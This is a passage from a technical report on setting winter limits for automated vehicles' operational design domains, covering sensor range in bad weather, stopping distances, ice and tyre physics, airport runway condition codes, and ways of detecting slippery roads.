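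In heavier rain the calculated range went up again, to 105 metres at 8 mm/h and 120 metres at 16 mm/h. Yu and colleagues then set the stopping distance equal to the range, much as in the inequality above, and obtained speed limits that rose as the rain got heavier, from 41 to 43 to 47 km/h. This is hard to believe as a general rule. The likely cause is that the target car happened to reflect least in the light rain. A manufacturer would do better to measure the range directly, with targets near its edge.

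These limits also depend heavily on the assumed response. With a response time of half a second, the simple inequality would allow about 90 km/h in the light rain, more than twice the limit that Yu and colleagues calculated. Their version assumes that the car is still accelerating during the response time, but they state neither the acceleration nor the time. Subramanian and Büker (2024), in *Study of Contactless Computer Vision-Based Road Condition Estimation Methods*, add that the method does not directly address slippery roads. It estimates μ from the depth of water on the road, so it does not account for ice.

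Fog weakens a laser pulse on the way out and again on the way back. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset, models the power returning from distance R as proportional to exp(−2αR), where α increases with the fog's density. Its densest fog has a visibility of 50 metres, the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast. If the fog weakens laser light about as much as visible light, the lidar receives 5% of 5%, or one four-hundredth, of the light it would receive from an object 50 metres away in clear air. When the fog itself scatters back more light than that, the lidar registers a point nearer to the car instead of the object.

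Falling snow similarly produces false lidar returns, hides objects and weakens the signal. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) cites an earlier study in which vehicle detection dropped by up to 50% in heavy snow, but warns that the study combined four datasets from different lidars, so some of the drop may come from differences between the sensors. Even if the 50% figure were reliable, an engineer couldn't derive R from it, because it doesn't show how far away the missed vehicles were. Simulations typically model snow in the air but leave out settled snow, which changes the shape of cars and their surroundings.

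*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates radar as very good in heavy rain, fog and snow, and cameras and lidar as poor. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data unchanged because simulated fog damage would not match any real failure. But radar can't simply replace the other sensors. In tests that included bad weather, *RAF* (2026) found that adding lidar to one system with cameras and radar raised its detection score from 41.5 to 66.4. Adding a camera to systems with lidar and radar sometimes made detection worse, apparently because weather had obscured the images. R therefore has to be the range of the whole system in that weather, not the range on its best sensor's data sheet.

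Dirt and ice on the car can reduce R even when the air is clear. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), snow and ice on sensor covers scatter light and weaken radio waves, so they can affect radar too. A car that has just driven through slush may have a much smaller R than one would expect from the weather report.

### From detection range to a written limit

*A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, by Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the company SETLabs, describes how to turn detection ranges into limits. The engineer first derives the required range from regulations, safety requirements and traffic rules, then determines what range the car's sensors achieve in each condition. Where the range is too short, the engineer either improves the sensors or excludes the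 condition from the ODD.

Their example is an automated lane-keeping system for speeds of up to 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, United Nations Regulation R157 requires a detection range of at least 150 metres. In a simulator, a camera detected a vehicle at 204.8 metres by day but only 135 metres at night without a light source. The researchers therefore excluded night driving for the car with only a camera. Adding a lidar increased the night range to 193.4 metres, which meets the requirement.

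Excluding night driving altogether is a severe restriction for a shortfall of 15 metres. By the stopping inequality, with a response time of half a second, 150 metres is enough at 130 km/h if μ is at least 0.50. At that grip, 135 metres is still enough for about 123 km/h, so a slightly lower speed limit at night might be sufficient.

By the same calculation, a car can meet the range requirement and still be going too fast for a winter road. With 150 metres of sight, the highest safe speed is about 117 km/h on a wet road at μ = 0.4, and 84 km/h on packed snow at 0.2. Eichenseer and colleagues leave manufacturers to measure how rain and fog affect their own sensors. The paper's table of earlier studies on sensor performance covers fog, rain and lighting, but not snow.

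### A speed for each combination

The highest speed depends on both grip and sight distance. The next table again assumes a flat, straight road and a response time of half a second.

| Sight distance R | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 65 km/h | 43 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 60 m | 97 km/h | 63 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 120 m | 143 km/h | 91 km/h | 54 km/h |

When braking takes up most of the stopping distance, the highest safe speed is close to √(2μgR). Halving either the grip μ or the sight distance R then lowers that speed by roughly 30%. If a snowstorm halves both, the car has to drive at about half the speed.

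An ODD with a separate threshold for each variable can't follow this pattern. Suppose it requires μ of at least 0.3 and a sight distance of at least 60 metres. The top speed then has to be 63 km/h for the car to be safe when both are at their minimum. The same limit applies on a dry road with a clear view, where the car could safely go much faster. If the manufacturer sets the top speed for the dry road, the car can't stop in time on a snowy one with the minimum grip and sight distance. Separate thresholds always give up either safety or availability, but they are easier to write and check, and may be good enough for a slow shuttle.

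The winter clause for the robotaxi has the same weakness. It allows 40 km/h in light snow. At that speed, the taxi needs about 21 metres to stop on a wet street with μ = 0.4, including half a second to respond. If the water has frozen and μ is 0.1, it needs about 68 metres. The clause forbids icy roads, so the 40 km/h limit is safe only if the taxi can detect ice.

A gap that is safe on an icy hill would be far too long on a flat, dry road, and few people would want to use a car that always kept it. Koopman and colleagues propose a compromise between a single worst-case limit and one that changes continuously. They suggest dividing the ODD into small regions, called micro-ODDs, each with its own strict bounds on grip, slope and so on. Engineers can then prove, where possible, that the car behaves safely within each region, but it remains uncertain whether the car has selected the right one.

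### Setting the limit by estimated risk

Lee and colleagues (2020) took a statistical approach, setting the ODD by comparing estimated risk with a preset tolerance. A related patent, *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, describes the method in detail. It divides a map into road segments and estimates the risk of each segment in each set of environmental conditions:

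Risk = Σ severityᵢ × exposureᵢ × likelihoodᵢ

The sum runs over types of object, such as pedestrians, trucks and traffic lights. Severity is the expected loss, for example in dollars, if the system fails to react properly to the object. Exposure measures how common the object is on that segment, and likelihood is the probability of that failure. The ODD includes the combinations of road and conditions whose risk is below the threshold. For example, it might allow driving on one street in light rain but on a stretch of motorway only in dry weather.

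This method has an advantage over the stopping inequality, which treats every obstacle alike. A system that is poor at detecting pedestrians may still be acceptable on a motorway, where there are hardly any. The method can also include failures unrelated to stopping distance, such as misreading a traffic light. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs* takes a similar approach, adding up the risks of the individual scenarios that make up an ODD.

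The manufacturer needs a lot of data for this method: how often each type of object appears on each segment, how the system performs in every combination of conditions, and what a failure costs, perhaps estimated from insurance payouts. The patent proposes collecting sensor data with a survey vehicle over several days and filling the gaps with simulation or altered recordings, such as lidar data with noise added to imitate rain or snow.

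The patent's example list of environmental conditions includes temperature, humidity and precipitation, but not grip or surface state. The list is open, so a manufacturer could add them. Without them, a dry bridge and an icy one on the same cold, clear night count as the same condition. If a bridge is icy on one such night in a hundred, and ice makes the risk fifty times as high, the average risk rises by only about half, so the bridge could stay below the threshold and remain in the ODD.

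The definition of failure is also a problem, because on ice the system may detect a pedestrian in good time, brake correctly and still hit them. In one version of the method, a human drives the car while the automated system only records what it would have perceived and planned. Since the system never brakes, its performance data do not show the effect of low grip.

Even with better definitions, there may be too few icy drives to estimate the risk. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on 2,827 ten-minute periods in Buffalo, a city known for its snow, and only 17 of those periods had snow. A car that handled 17 encounters with ice without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 emergency stops on ice would take about 30,000 such stops without a failure.

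For ice, the stopping inequality needs far less data than a risk estimate. An engineer can set a speed limit before the car has ever driven on ice, using a pessimistic μ, the steepest gradient on the route and a measured detection range. The inequality does not cover cases where the software fails to recognise a pedestrian in falling snow. A risk estimate suits that kind of failure better, provided the failure happens often enough in ordinary winter weather for a manufacturer to measure it.

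## Why snow, ice and cold do not fit fixed limits

A speed limit based on a pessimistic μ keeps the car safe but makes it slow all winter. To allow higher speeds on good winter roads, the ODD has to distinguish them from bad ones. The obvious quantities to set limits on, such as temperature and snowfall, are only weakly related to grip, partly because of how ice behaves.

### Why ice is slipperiest near its melting point

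Ice has a very thin liquid-like film on its surface even below 0 °C, an effect called premelting. *Elastic Coulomb-levitation* (2015) cites measurements from 1998 that put the film at up to 11 nanometres thick at −10 °C, 32 at −1 °C and 70 at −0.7 °C. Simulations by Bore, Persson and Sveinsson in *Why ice is so slippery* (2026) give a much thinner film between ice and glass, about half a nanometre in deep cold and one nanometre within a degree of melting. Researchers still disagree about the thickness, but in both cases it grows as the ice warms.

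Bore and colleagues argue that this film makes ice somewhat slippery at rest and that frictional heat makes it more slippery during sliding. Two surfaces touch only at small high points, where sliding heats them. At about 0.1 metres per second, the contact is already close to the melting point. The film becomes about ten times thicker and a hundred times less viscous, so friction falls. The model agrees well with experiments on glass and on granite curling stones. However, other researchers give heat a smaller role, and Bore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus.

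For sliding too slow to produce much heat, their model reduces to:

μ = (σ_c / σ_P) × (1 − T / T_m)^0.61

T is the temperature of the ice and T_m its melting point, both in kelvin. σ_c sets the strength of the contact against sliding (59 megapascals, fitted to experiments), and σ_P is the hardness of the ice (35 megapascals). The formula gives a μ of about 0.3 at −20 °C, 0.15 at −5 °C and 0.05 at −1 °C. The curve is steepest just below the melting point, so one degree of warming or cooling changes μ far more at −1 °C than at −20 °C.

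Those values are for glass, but experiments on rubber reviewed in *Rubber Friction* (Persson and Xu, 2025) show a similar pattern. At −5.4 °C, the measured friction almost exactly matched what bumps in the ice would cause by deforming the rubber, which suggests that a film had removed nearly all the other resistance. At −30 °C, friction was much higher. Below about −20 °C, rubber slides on ice much as ice slides on ice, probably because fragments of ice stick to the rubber. Very close to the melting point, a tyre may float on a film of water.

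The trend doesn't hold for every material and every kind of motion. In *Nanorheology of interfacial water during ice gliding* (2019), a small glass bead slid only 1 to 30 micrometres over ice, and its friction rose as the ice neared its melting point. Rubber measurements are the better guide for tyres. They show that an ice-covered road is usually worse at −1 °C than at −20 °C, so a rule that treats colder ice as more dangerous has the order backwards.

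### How rubber changes in the cold

Rubber is soft when warm and glassy when very cold. Persson and Xu put the difference in stiffness at about a thousandfold. The glass transition temperature, T_g, marks the change for slow deformation. *Rubber adhesion and friction* (2020) lists T_g values of −28 °C and −39 °C for two summer tread compounds and −46 °C for a winter compound. A summer tyre therefore doesn't become glassy at 7 °C, or even at −10 °C.

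It does get stiffer, because rubber responds to cold much as it responds to faster deformation. An approximate formula for simple compounds is:

log₁₀ a = −17.4 × (T − T_g) / (T − T_g + 51.6)

Here *a* expresses how far the rubber's response shifts along the frequency scale at temperature T. By this formula, cooling from 7 °C to −10 °C has the same effect as deforming the rubber about 45 times faster for the winter compound, and about 85 and 330 times faster for the two summer compounds. These figures are rough because real tread compounds follow the formula only over a limited range. The rubber's response changes gradually with temperature, without an abrupt change at 7 °C.

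Cold stiffens rubber, so it fits less closely into the texture of the road. But rubber also grips by losing energy as the texture deforms it, and it loses the most energy in the transition between its soft and glassy states. This means moderate cooling can increase grip on a bare road, so cold alone is a poor reason to take a car off a dry road. An earlier paper that shares the main title *Rubber friction* with Persson and Xu's includes skid-tester measurements of tread rubber on a road surface. Friction fell in those measurements as the temperature rose.

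### What the 7 °C rule rests on

The tyre trade commonly advises drivers to change to winter tyres when the temperature drops below 7 °C. *Winterreifen im Winter!* (2024), a leaflet from the German motor trade association Deutsches Kraftfahrzeuggewerbe, supports this with a test by the Swiss motoring club TCS on wet ground at exactly 7 °C. The association's companion leaflet, *Sommerreifen im Sommer!*, has TCS results for warmer roads. The table gives the braking distances, with the average μ each implies in brackets.

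| Test | Winter tyre | All-season tyre | Summer tyre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 30–36 °C, from 80 km/h | 31.0 m (0.81) | 27.3 m (0.92) | 25.9 m (0.97) |
| Wet, 16 °C, from 80 km/h | 41.0 m (0.61) | 37.6 m (0.67) | 37.6 m (0.67) |
| Wet, 7 °C, from 80 km/h | 36.2 m (0.70) | 37.6 m (0.67) | 42.7 m (0.59) |
| Snow, −3 °C, from 50 km/h | 29.1 m (0.34) | 29.4 m (0.33) | 63.1 m (0.16) |

The winter tyre performs better on a wet road at 7 °C. If the two wet tests are comparable, the temperature at which the tyres perform equally well is above 7 °C but below 16 °C.

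The effect of temperature is hard to isolate in outdoor tests. Benson explains in *Summer, All Season and Winter Tyres Tested at 0c to15c* that braking tests on five sets of tyres take about an hour, and the weather can change in that time. Benson therefore tested in an indoor facility in northern Finland. According to a summary, *Testing Winter, Summer, and All-Season Tires at Different Temperatures*, the summer tyre stopped shortest on a dry surface at every temperature from 0 to 8 °C, but on a wet surface only at 15 °C. The summary also says that the summer tyre's wet braking distance grew abruptly below 7 °C, but the wet tests took place at 2, 6, 10 and 15 °C, so they can't show that the change begins at exactly 7 °C.

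SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, finds no clear evidence that winter tyres improve safety at 7 °C and below, and hardly any crash studies compare them with summer tyres. *Die 7-Grad-Lüge*, in the German magazine Auto Bild, goes further and calls the rule of using winter tyres at these temperatures a lie. That seems too strong, since the rule is reasonable advice for someone who drives on cold, wet roads and wants to change tyres before the first snow. However, it is no basis for an ODD limit, because it compares tyres and does not indicate whether the road is slippery.

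The choice of tyre matters much more on snow. In the TCS test, the summer tyre had less than half the grip of the winter tyre. Winter treads have a softer compound and many fine slits, whose edges bite into packed snow. Potter's *Michelin's Winter Tires Were Put To The Test* describes a 2026 comparison in which a Nordic winter tyre led on snow and ice but needed more distance to stop on warmer roads and came last in deep water.

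Tyres differ widely even within one category. In 2025 Tyre Reviews results, one budget tyre took 70.5 metres to stop on a wet road, compared with 52 for the winter reference tyre and 47.8 for the summer one. The budget tyre did well on snow, stopping in 28.6 metres, compared with 51.1 for the summer tyre. An ODD that requires only "winter tyres" therefore leaves μ very uncertain. Naming the approved models, or setting a minimum measured performance, would be safer.

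### What happened to the road earlier

Current weather readings can be identical on two streets when only one is icy. Both streets may have the same air temperature, a clear sky and no snowfall for twelve hours, but on the icy one, the previous day's sun melted a bank of ploughed snow, and the water ran across the road and froze after dark.

Ice can also form without rain, snow or meltwater. On a clear night, the road surface may cool below both freezing and the temperature at which the air next to it becomes saturated with respect to ice. Water vapour then settles on the road as frost. A dry road at −3 °C may therefore stay dry or frost over, depending on humidity and wind.

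Salt lowers the freezing point of water in proportion to its concentration. If a lorry spreads 10 grams of salt per square metre on a film of water 0.1 millimetres deep, the resulting brine freezes at about −6 °C. If melting snow then deepens the film to 0.5 millimetres, the freezing point rises to about −1.3 °C. A street that was safe at −3 °C in the evening can therefore freeze during the night without getting any colder. Salt also takes time to work. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Airport Field Condition Assessments and Winter Operations Safety* (2016), a dry chemical may need an hour or more to melt ice near the lowest temperature at which it works.

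Sand works differently, by digging into the ice. In a simple calculation by Persson and Xu, sand covering about 4% of ice near its melting point could raise μ to as much as 1. A typical dose of 150 grams per square metre comes close to that coverage if the grains have a radius of 1 millimetre. In practice the grains lie unevenly, and one study Persson and Xu cite measured a μ of only about 0.3. In the same calculation, coverage above about 18% gives a μ below 0.2, which may be worse than clean ice at temperatures below −5 °C. The FAA notes that cold sand also fails to stick to ice below about −7 °C because there is no water film to hold it, so wind and traffic can carry it away.

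Ploughs remove loose snow but may leave a thin layer that traffic packs down. Tyres that spin or lock polish this layer, especially at junctions and on hills, where cars most need grip. Persson and Xu describe the same effect in laboratory tests, where repeated sliding over one patch of ice made it much smoother. The term "packed snow" can therefore cover two quite different surfaces on the same street, before and after the morning traffic.

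### Changes within a few metres

A wall or a row of trees may shade a stretch of road all day, so ice survives there while the road on either side dries. At 50 km/h, a car crosses a 20-metre shaded stretch in under a second and a half. A bridge can also be the only frozen part of a route.

Some of this variation is predictable. *The Urban Toolkit* (2023), a paper on software for analysing city data, includes a map of Boston that rates the risk of winter falls on each pavement by how much of it is brick or granite and how much shade it gets on the shortest day of the year. A similar map could show a robotaxi company where roads are likely to be slippery. But the Boston map does not include measurements of ice, and shaded streets are not slippery when they are dry.

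Grip also varies across the width of a lane. Passing tyres can wear two bare tracks through the snow and leave a slippery ridge between them. Elsewhere, traffic polishes the tracks and makes them more slippery than the snow around them. A car that steers around a parked van may move one or more wheels from good grip to bad.

The most awkward case is when the left and right wheels have different grip. A 1,500 kg car might have its left wheels on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) and its right wheels on ice (μ = 0.1). If each side carries half the weight, the left tyres can brake with about 5,900 newtons and the right ones with about 740. The average μ is 0.45, as on an ordinary wet road. But if the left and right wheels are 1.5 metres apart, full braking also produces a torque of nearly 3,900 newton metres, which turns the car towards the dry side.

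When the tires on one side have more grip than those on the other, braking creates a torque that the car has to steer against. Anti-lock braking systems commonly limit braking on the side with more grip to keep the car controllable, so the car can't brake as hard as the average grip would allow. A single minimum friction coefficient (μ) in the ODD would not account for this, so the ODD also needs either a limit on the difference in μ between the two sides or a lower assumed μ for roads with patches of ice.

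### Falling snow and lying snow

The intensity of snowfall is a rate, whereas the snow on the road is what remains after hours or days of gains and losses:

depth now = earlier depth + snow fallen − snow melted − snow removed

The amount of snow on a road depends on melting, ploughing and wind as well as snowfall. Snow from a heavy shower may melt as it lands on a warm road and leave the surface wet. An unploughed side street may still have packed snow on it three days later, under a clear sky. Wind can remove snow from a road, or form a drift across an open one after the snowfall has stopped.

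A forecast of light snow is a poor guide to how deep the snow on a road will be. Suppose snow falls at a rate equal to half a millimetre of water per hour and is ten times as deep as the water it contains. If none melts, the road will be under 3 millimetres of snow after 36 minutes. For comparison, airports treat a runway with more than 3 millimetres of snow as considerably more slippery.

A limit on snow depth is not enough either, because grip also depends on how wet the snow is. Persson and Xu explain that dry snow packs into the grooves of the tread, and the tyre can slide only by shearing it off. If grooves cover half the contact area and the snow in them is under about the same pressure as the rest, this could add around 0.5 to the friction coefficient μ. Slush is harder to squeeze out from under the tyre than water and can act as a lubricant even at fairly low speeds. A slight rise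 in temperature may therefore make the road more slippery while reducing the depth of the snow.

The robotaxi clause is therefore right to set separate limits for falling snow and snow-covered roads.

### Why a box of separate limits fails

Even in a much simpler winter, with no salt or leftover ice, separate limits on road surface temperature and moisture can't describe which roads are safe. The grid below shows combinations of temperature and moisture. "Grip" means enough grip for the car to drive.

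| Road surface temperature | Dry | Damp | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 °C | Grip | Grip | Grip |
| +1 °C | Grip | Grip | Grip |
| −2 °C | Grip | Ice | Ice |
| −10 °C | Grip | Ice | Ice |

Eight of the twelve cells are safe, and they form an L on its side. An ODD with a minimum temperature and a separate maximum for moisture always selects a rectangle. A rectangle that includes both the dry road at −10 °C and the wet road at +5 °C must allow wet roads and temperatures down to −10 °C, so it also includes the wet road at −10 °C, which is icy.

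The manufacturer can choose between three unsatisfactory boxes. One requires temperatures above freezing and keeps six of the eight safe cells. Another requires a dry road and keeps four. The third keeps all eight but also includes the four icy cells. Moving the temperature threshold doesn't help, because the eight safe cells don't form a box.

A conditional limit solves this part of the problem. In the style of ASAM's draft notation, it might read:

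```
keep(road_temperature <= 0 => surface == dry)
```

Under this rule, a road at or below freezing must be dry. The rule selects exactly the eight safe cells. Subramanian and Büker likewise describe low grip as an ODD exit that results from a combination of scenery and environment, although they found that researchers had not explored weather-related exits in detail.

When salt is included, however, the water on the damp road at −2 °C may be liquid or frozen, depending on whether a salting lorry has passed. Grip is a function μ(T, w, h), where T is the surface temperature, w is the moisture and h is everything else that matters, including salt, polishing and older ice. If, for the same T and w, one value of h puts μ above the required minimum and another puts it below, no rule based on temperature and moisture alone, however complicated, can classify both cases correctly.

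The manufacturer can exclude such a cell, which keeps the taxis off many safely salted roads, or include it and accept that some roads will be icy. The only other option is to find out more about h. Salting records would help, but they show only what the lorry spread, and rain or meltwater may since have diluted it. With a direct measurement of μ, the manufacturer would not need the missing history, provided that the measurement came in time.

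### How airports classify winter surfaces

Airports do use fixed classes for snow and ice. After a Boeing 737 overran a runway in December 2005, the FAA found that the industry lacked adequate guidance for runways with snow, ice or slush. It worked with airlines, aircraft manufacturers and others on a table that converts a description of the surface into a code from 6 to 0. The pilots' version, FAA's *Operational Runway Condition Assessment Matrix (RCAM) Braking Action Codes and Definitions* (2016), pairs the codes with the braking pilots can expect.

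| Code | What is on the runway | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing (dry) | Not specified |
| 5 | Frost; water, slush or snow up to 3 mm deep | Good |
| 4 | Compacted snow, air at −15 °C or colder | Good to medium |
| 3 | Compacted snow, air warmer than −15 °C; over 3 mm of dry or wet snow; any snow over compacted snow; a runway known to be slippery when wet | Medium |
| 2 | Over 3 mm of water or slush | Medium to poor |
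| 1 | Ice | Poor |
| 0 | Wet ice; slush or snow over ice; water over compacted snow | Nil |

Transport Canada's *Cracking the Code* has the same division at −15 °C. Under the CAA's *Runway Surface Condition Assessment and Reporting* (2021), British airports also report codes from 0 to 6, along with how much of the runway is covered and how deep the covering is. The FAA describes its codes as harmonised with Annex 14, the aerodrome standard of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

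The table fits the physics well. Compacted snow gets a better code when it is colder, and deep slush gets a worse code than deep snow. Water on top of compacted snow lowers the code from 3 or 4 to 0. The table does not include snowfall intensity, and air temperature affects the code only for compacted snow.

Winter surfaces can fit fixed classes as long as the classes describe the surface itself, which is a fair objection to the idea that no written winter limit can work. A set of weather limits fails because the state of the surface has to be inferred from other conditions, whereas an airport sends someone to look at it.

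Even then, airports may need to adjust the codes. The FAA warns that surfaces may be more slippery than their codes indicate at −3 °C and warmer, and tells airports to monitor them more closely and lower the code if necessary. An airport may also raise the code for ice from 1 to as high as 3 if a calibrated device measures a μ of at least 0.40 and all other observations agree, so "ice" can mean anything from poor to medium braking.

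In this system, airports may use measured friction values (μ) to adjust a code or follow a trend. The FAA no longer lets them send these values to pilots, because it found no consistent relation between the values and how well aircraft brake. Aircraft manufacturers instead work out how their aircraft perform on each type and depth of contamination.

### Why roads are harder than runways

An airport has staff who can inspect its few runways, but nobody inspects each of a city's thousands of streets before the next car arrives. Airport staff must update the runway report whenever the surface changes. After snowfall, ploughing, sanding or chemical treatment, aircraft should wait until someone has reassessed the runway. Pilots who have just landed add their own reports. If the surface rates a 0, the reporting system rejects the code and prompts the airport to close the runway until the danger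 has passed.

Scale is another difference. Airports report a code for each third of the runway, so on a runway 3 kilometres long, each code covers a kilometre. US airports report no codes if contamination covers 25% of the runway or less, although they must still describe it. An aircraft uses a large part of the runway to stop, so a short icy patch affects only part of its braking. A car, however, may do all its braking on one frozen bridge. A 30-metre bridge makes up 3% of a kilometre of road and would hardly affect the average for that kilometre.

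The runway codes also don't transfer directly to cars. The table rates braking on frost as good, but that rating reflects aircraft performance and doesn't show how a robotaxi's tyres would behave on a frosty bridge. A manufacturer could still copy the method by defining surface classes that include depth and layers, then measuring how its own car brakes and steers on each. The resulting ODD would be far clearer than one that excludes "icy roads", but the car would still have to recognise the class while driving.

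## How a vehicle can tell that the road is slippery

A car needs to detect a slippery surface before reaching it. Slowing from 50 to 20 km/h at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared takes about 47 metres, including the distance covered during a half-second response time. Slowing from 80 to 20 km/h takes about 127 metres. A method that detects ice only under the wheels is too late to slow the car before the first frozen bridge, although it can still warn of the next one.

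### Estimating grip from wheel slip

A braking tyre turns slightly more slowly than the car moves, and a driven tyre slightly faster. The difference is called slip:

κ = (rω − v) / v

Here r is the wheel's radius, ω its speed of rotation and v the car's speed. The force on the tyre at first rises almost in proportion to slip, then levels off and reaches a maximum. The force divided by the load equals μ only at that maximum. Below it, the ratio shows how much grip the tyre is using, but not how much more is available.

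A car cruising at 50 km/h on a level road uses very little grip, because its tyres only overcome air and rolling resistance, which together equal about 2% of its weight. Gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared needs a μ of 0.10, which even smooth ice can barely provide. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) estimates μ as the highest value reached without slipping. This works for a racing car, which regularly drives near the limit of its grip. But a robotaxi that never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared would get an estimate of about 0.2 on dry asphalt, as if it were on packed snow.

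Some researchers have tried to infer μ from how steeply the force rises at low slip. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, notes that this slope is hard to measure reliably in gentle driving and does not always match μ on different surfaces. Slip while cruising is typically below 0.1%, so at 50 km/h the wheel speed and vehicle speed differ by less than 0.05 km/h. One millimetre of tread wear changes the wheel's radius by more than 0.1%.

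Ojala compared several methods of estimating the friction coefficient, μ, in a simulation with sharp braking, acceleration and steering. Ordinary estimators, which update their estimate during the drive, were wrong by 0.26 to 0.29 on average, more than the typical difference between packed snow and a wet road. Versions that ignored moments with too little slip reduced the error to between 0.10 and 0.14. Ojala's own method, which analyses the whole recording after the drive and uses only moments with slip above about 15%, reduced it to 0.05. Ojala expects this method to do worse in normal driving, when tyres rarely reach the limit of their grip.

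A car could test the grip by braking deliberately. To show that μ is at least 0.3, it has to brake at about 2.9 metres per second squared. Braking this hard for half a second from 50 km/h slows the car by about 5 km/h. The passengers feel it, the driver behind may have to react, and on ice the wheels may start to lock just when the car needs to steer. The result applies only to the roughly 7 metres of road that the car covered during the test. A car with a motor on each axle could brake one axle and drive the other to keep its speed constant, but this wears the tyres and still uses grip that the car may need for steering. Test braking makes most sense at low speed on an empty street, for example just after a robotaxi leaves its depot.

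Machine learning may extract more information about the road surface from gentle driving. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) used about 30 hours of data from an electric car on winter tyres, mostly on public roads. Its models classified the surface from patterns in wheel speeds, motor torque and acceleration over two or four seconds. The better model detected 92% of the periods on snow or ice and correctly classified 98% of those on dry or damp roads. Test periods could overlap with training periods from the same drive, so these figures may be too high.

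Even at that accuracy, false alarms would be common. If 1% of a car's driving is on snow or ice, 100 of every 10,000 periods are slippery, and the model detects 92 of them. It also raises an alarm in 198 (2%) of the other 9,900 periods, so about two in three alarms are false.

Hariharan and colleagues excluded wet roads, partly because tyres behave much the same on wet and dry roads in gentle driving. Their results so far do not show whether the method can tell a wet bridge from an icy one. The method's output also takes about three seconds to settle. A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in that time and may already have crossed the bridge. Subramanian and Büker point out that any method based on slip can detect a slippery patch only after the car reaches it.

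### Cameras and infrared sensors

Software can classify the road surface ahead from camera images, but some surfaces look alike. *Preliminary Feasibility Evaluation of Groove-Filling Thermochromic Polyurea Composites* (2026) describes black ice as a thin, transparent film that forms in irregular patches and often looks like a wet road. According to *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), even people can easily mistake a snowy, partly wet road for a fully wet or icy one.

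*RoadFormer* (2025) trained a classifier on a collection of one million road images. Its most noticeable errors were between dry and wet roads, and between wet roads and standing water. These errors did not involve ice, which is encouraging, but according to the paper, subjective labelling may have contributed to them. If labellers mistook clear ice for water, a model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

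Near-infrared sensors avoid this problem because water and ice absorb near-infrared light differently. The sensor shines several wavelengths at the road and compares how much of each comes back. For *Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data* (2024), Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues drove 1,538 kilometres in Finland with a sensor that uses three wavelengths to estimate the thickness of water, ice and snow. It also gives a grip value, probably calculated from these thicknesses, which the researchers assume is accurate to within 0.1 at best. That value describes a small spot close to the car and does not account for the car's tyres.

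To extend the range, the researchers used the sensor's readings to train a model for the car's cameras and lidar. They matched each reading with the same spot in an earlier image, taken when that spot was up to 50 metres ahead. The model can estimate grip across the whole road, including differences between wheel tracks and the snow around them. Lidar may help separate water from ice because it also uses near-infrared light. A range of 50 metres is only just enough for the comfortable slowdown from 50 km/h, and far too short for the one from 80 km/h.

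A later study, *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues, 2025), used data from the same drives, but only from the ordinary camera. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) combined images from New York's roadside cameras with weather data, which could give a car information about roads far beyond the range of its sensors. The table compares the main results.

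| Study | Data | Classes | Result | Separate classes for wet and ice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hariharan and colleagues | About 30 hours of signals from one car | Dry or damp; snow or ice | 89% to 92% of slippery periods detected | No, wet roads excluded |
| *RoadFormer* | One million images | Dry, wet, standing water, snow, ice | 96.5% correct | Yes |
| Maanpää and colleagues | 1,538 km in Finland | Dry, wet, snowy, icy, slushy | 94.9% correct | Yes, labelled by an infrared sensor |
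| *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* | About 22,000 roadside images | Severe snow, snow, wet, dry, poor visibility, obstructed | 81.5% correct on new cameras | No, there is no ice class |

None of these overall figures measures how often the system mistakes clear ice for water. The Finnish data come closest, but most of them are from dry, wet or snowy roads, so a model could do badly on ice and still reach 94.9%. Anyone judging such a system should ask what share of clear ice it labels "wet" on roads and days not used to train it.

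Hyperspectral cameras, which record many narrow bands of light, are another option. *Surface Ice Detection Using Hyperspectral Imaging and Machine Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that distinguished dry, wet and icy asphalt with more than 90% accuracy.

An infrared thermometer measures the heat radiation from the road surface, usually at a spot close to the car, so the car does not have to estimate road temperature from air temperature. However, *Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models* (2025) notes that infrared and thermal cameras cannot easily distinguish freezing from mere cooling.

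Moisture sensors in the wheel arches can detect the sound or impact of water that the tyres throw up, but only once the car is driving through it. Ice produces no spray, so if the sensors detect none, the road may be either dry or icy. Spray from a road at −2 °C suggests that salt is keeping the water liquid. If the spray stops on a bridge while the surface is below freezing, the water may have turned to ice.

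### Roadside stations and warnings from other cars

Road authorities already measure much of what a car cannot detect from a distance. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) describes data from road weather stations, including grip, the depth of water, snow and ice, and separate surface classes for frost, ice, slush and salted wet roads. Some sensors are embedded in the road and others measure it optically from above. The salt classes are particularly useful when a road is damp at −2 °C, because salt may have kept it from freezing.

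A station measures only its own spot, so its location matters. According to *Preventing Black Ice Caused by Freezing Rain and Frost* (2026), Canada concentrates monitoring on places that freeze most often, such as bridges and tunnel entrances. In Germany and Austria, sensors at vulnerable points automatically trigger brine sprayers. A car could use the same readings if they reach it in time.

Other cars can fill some of the gaps between stations. If a car's anti-lock brakes activate on an icy bridge, the car can send the location to the cars behind. Ojala suggests sharing maps of measured grip in this way. However, the first car gets no warning, and a car that crosses the ice without braking hard may have nothing to report. A grip measurement from a car with winter tyres may also be too high for a car with worn tyres.

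### How a road weather model works

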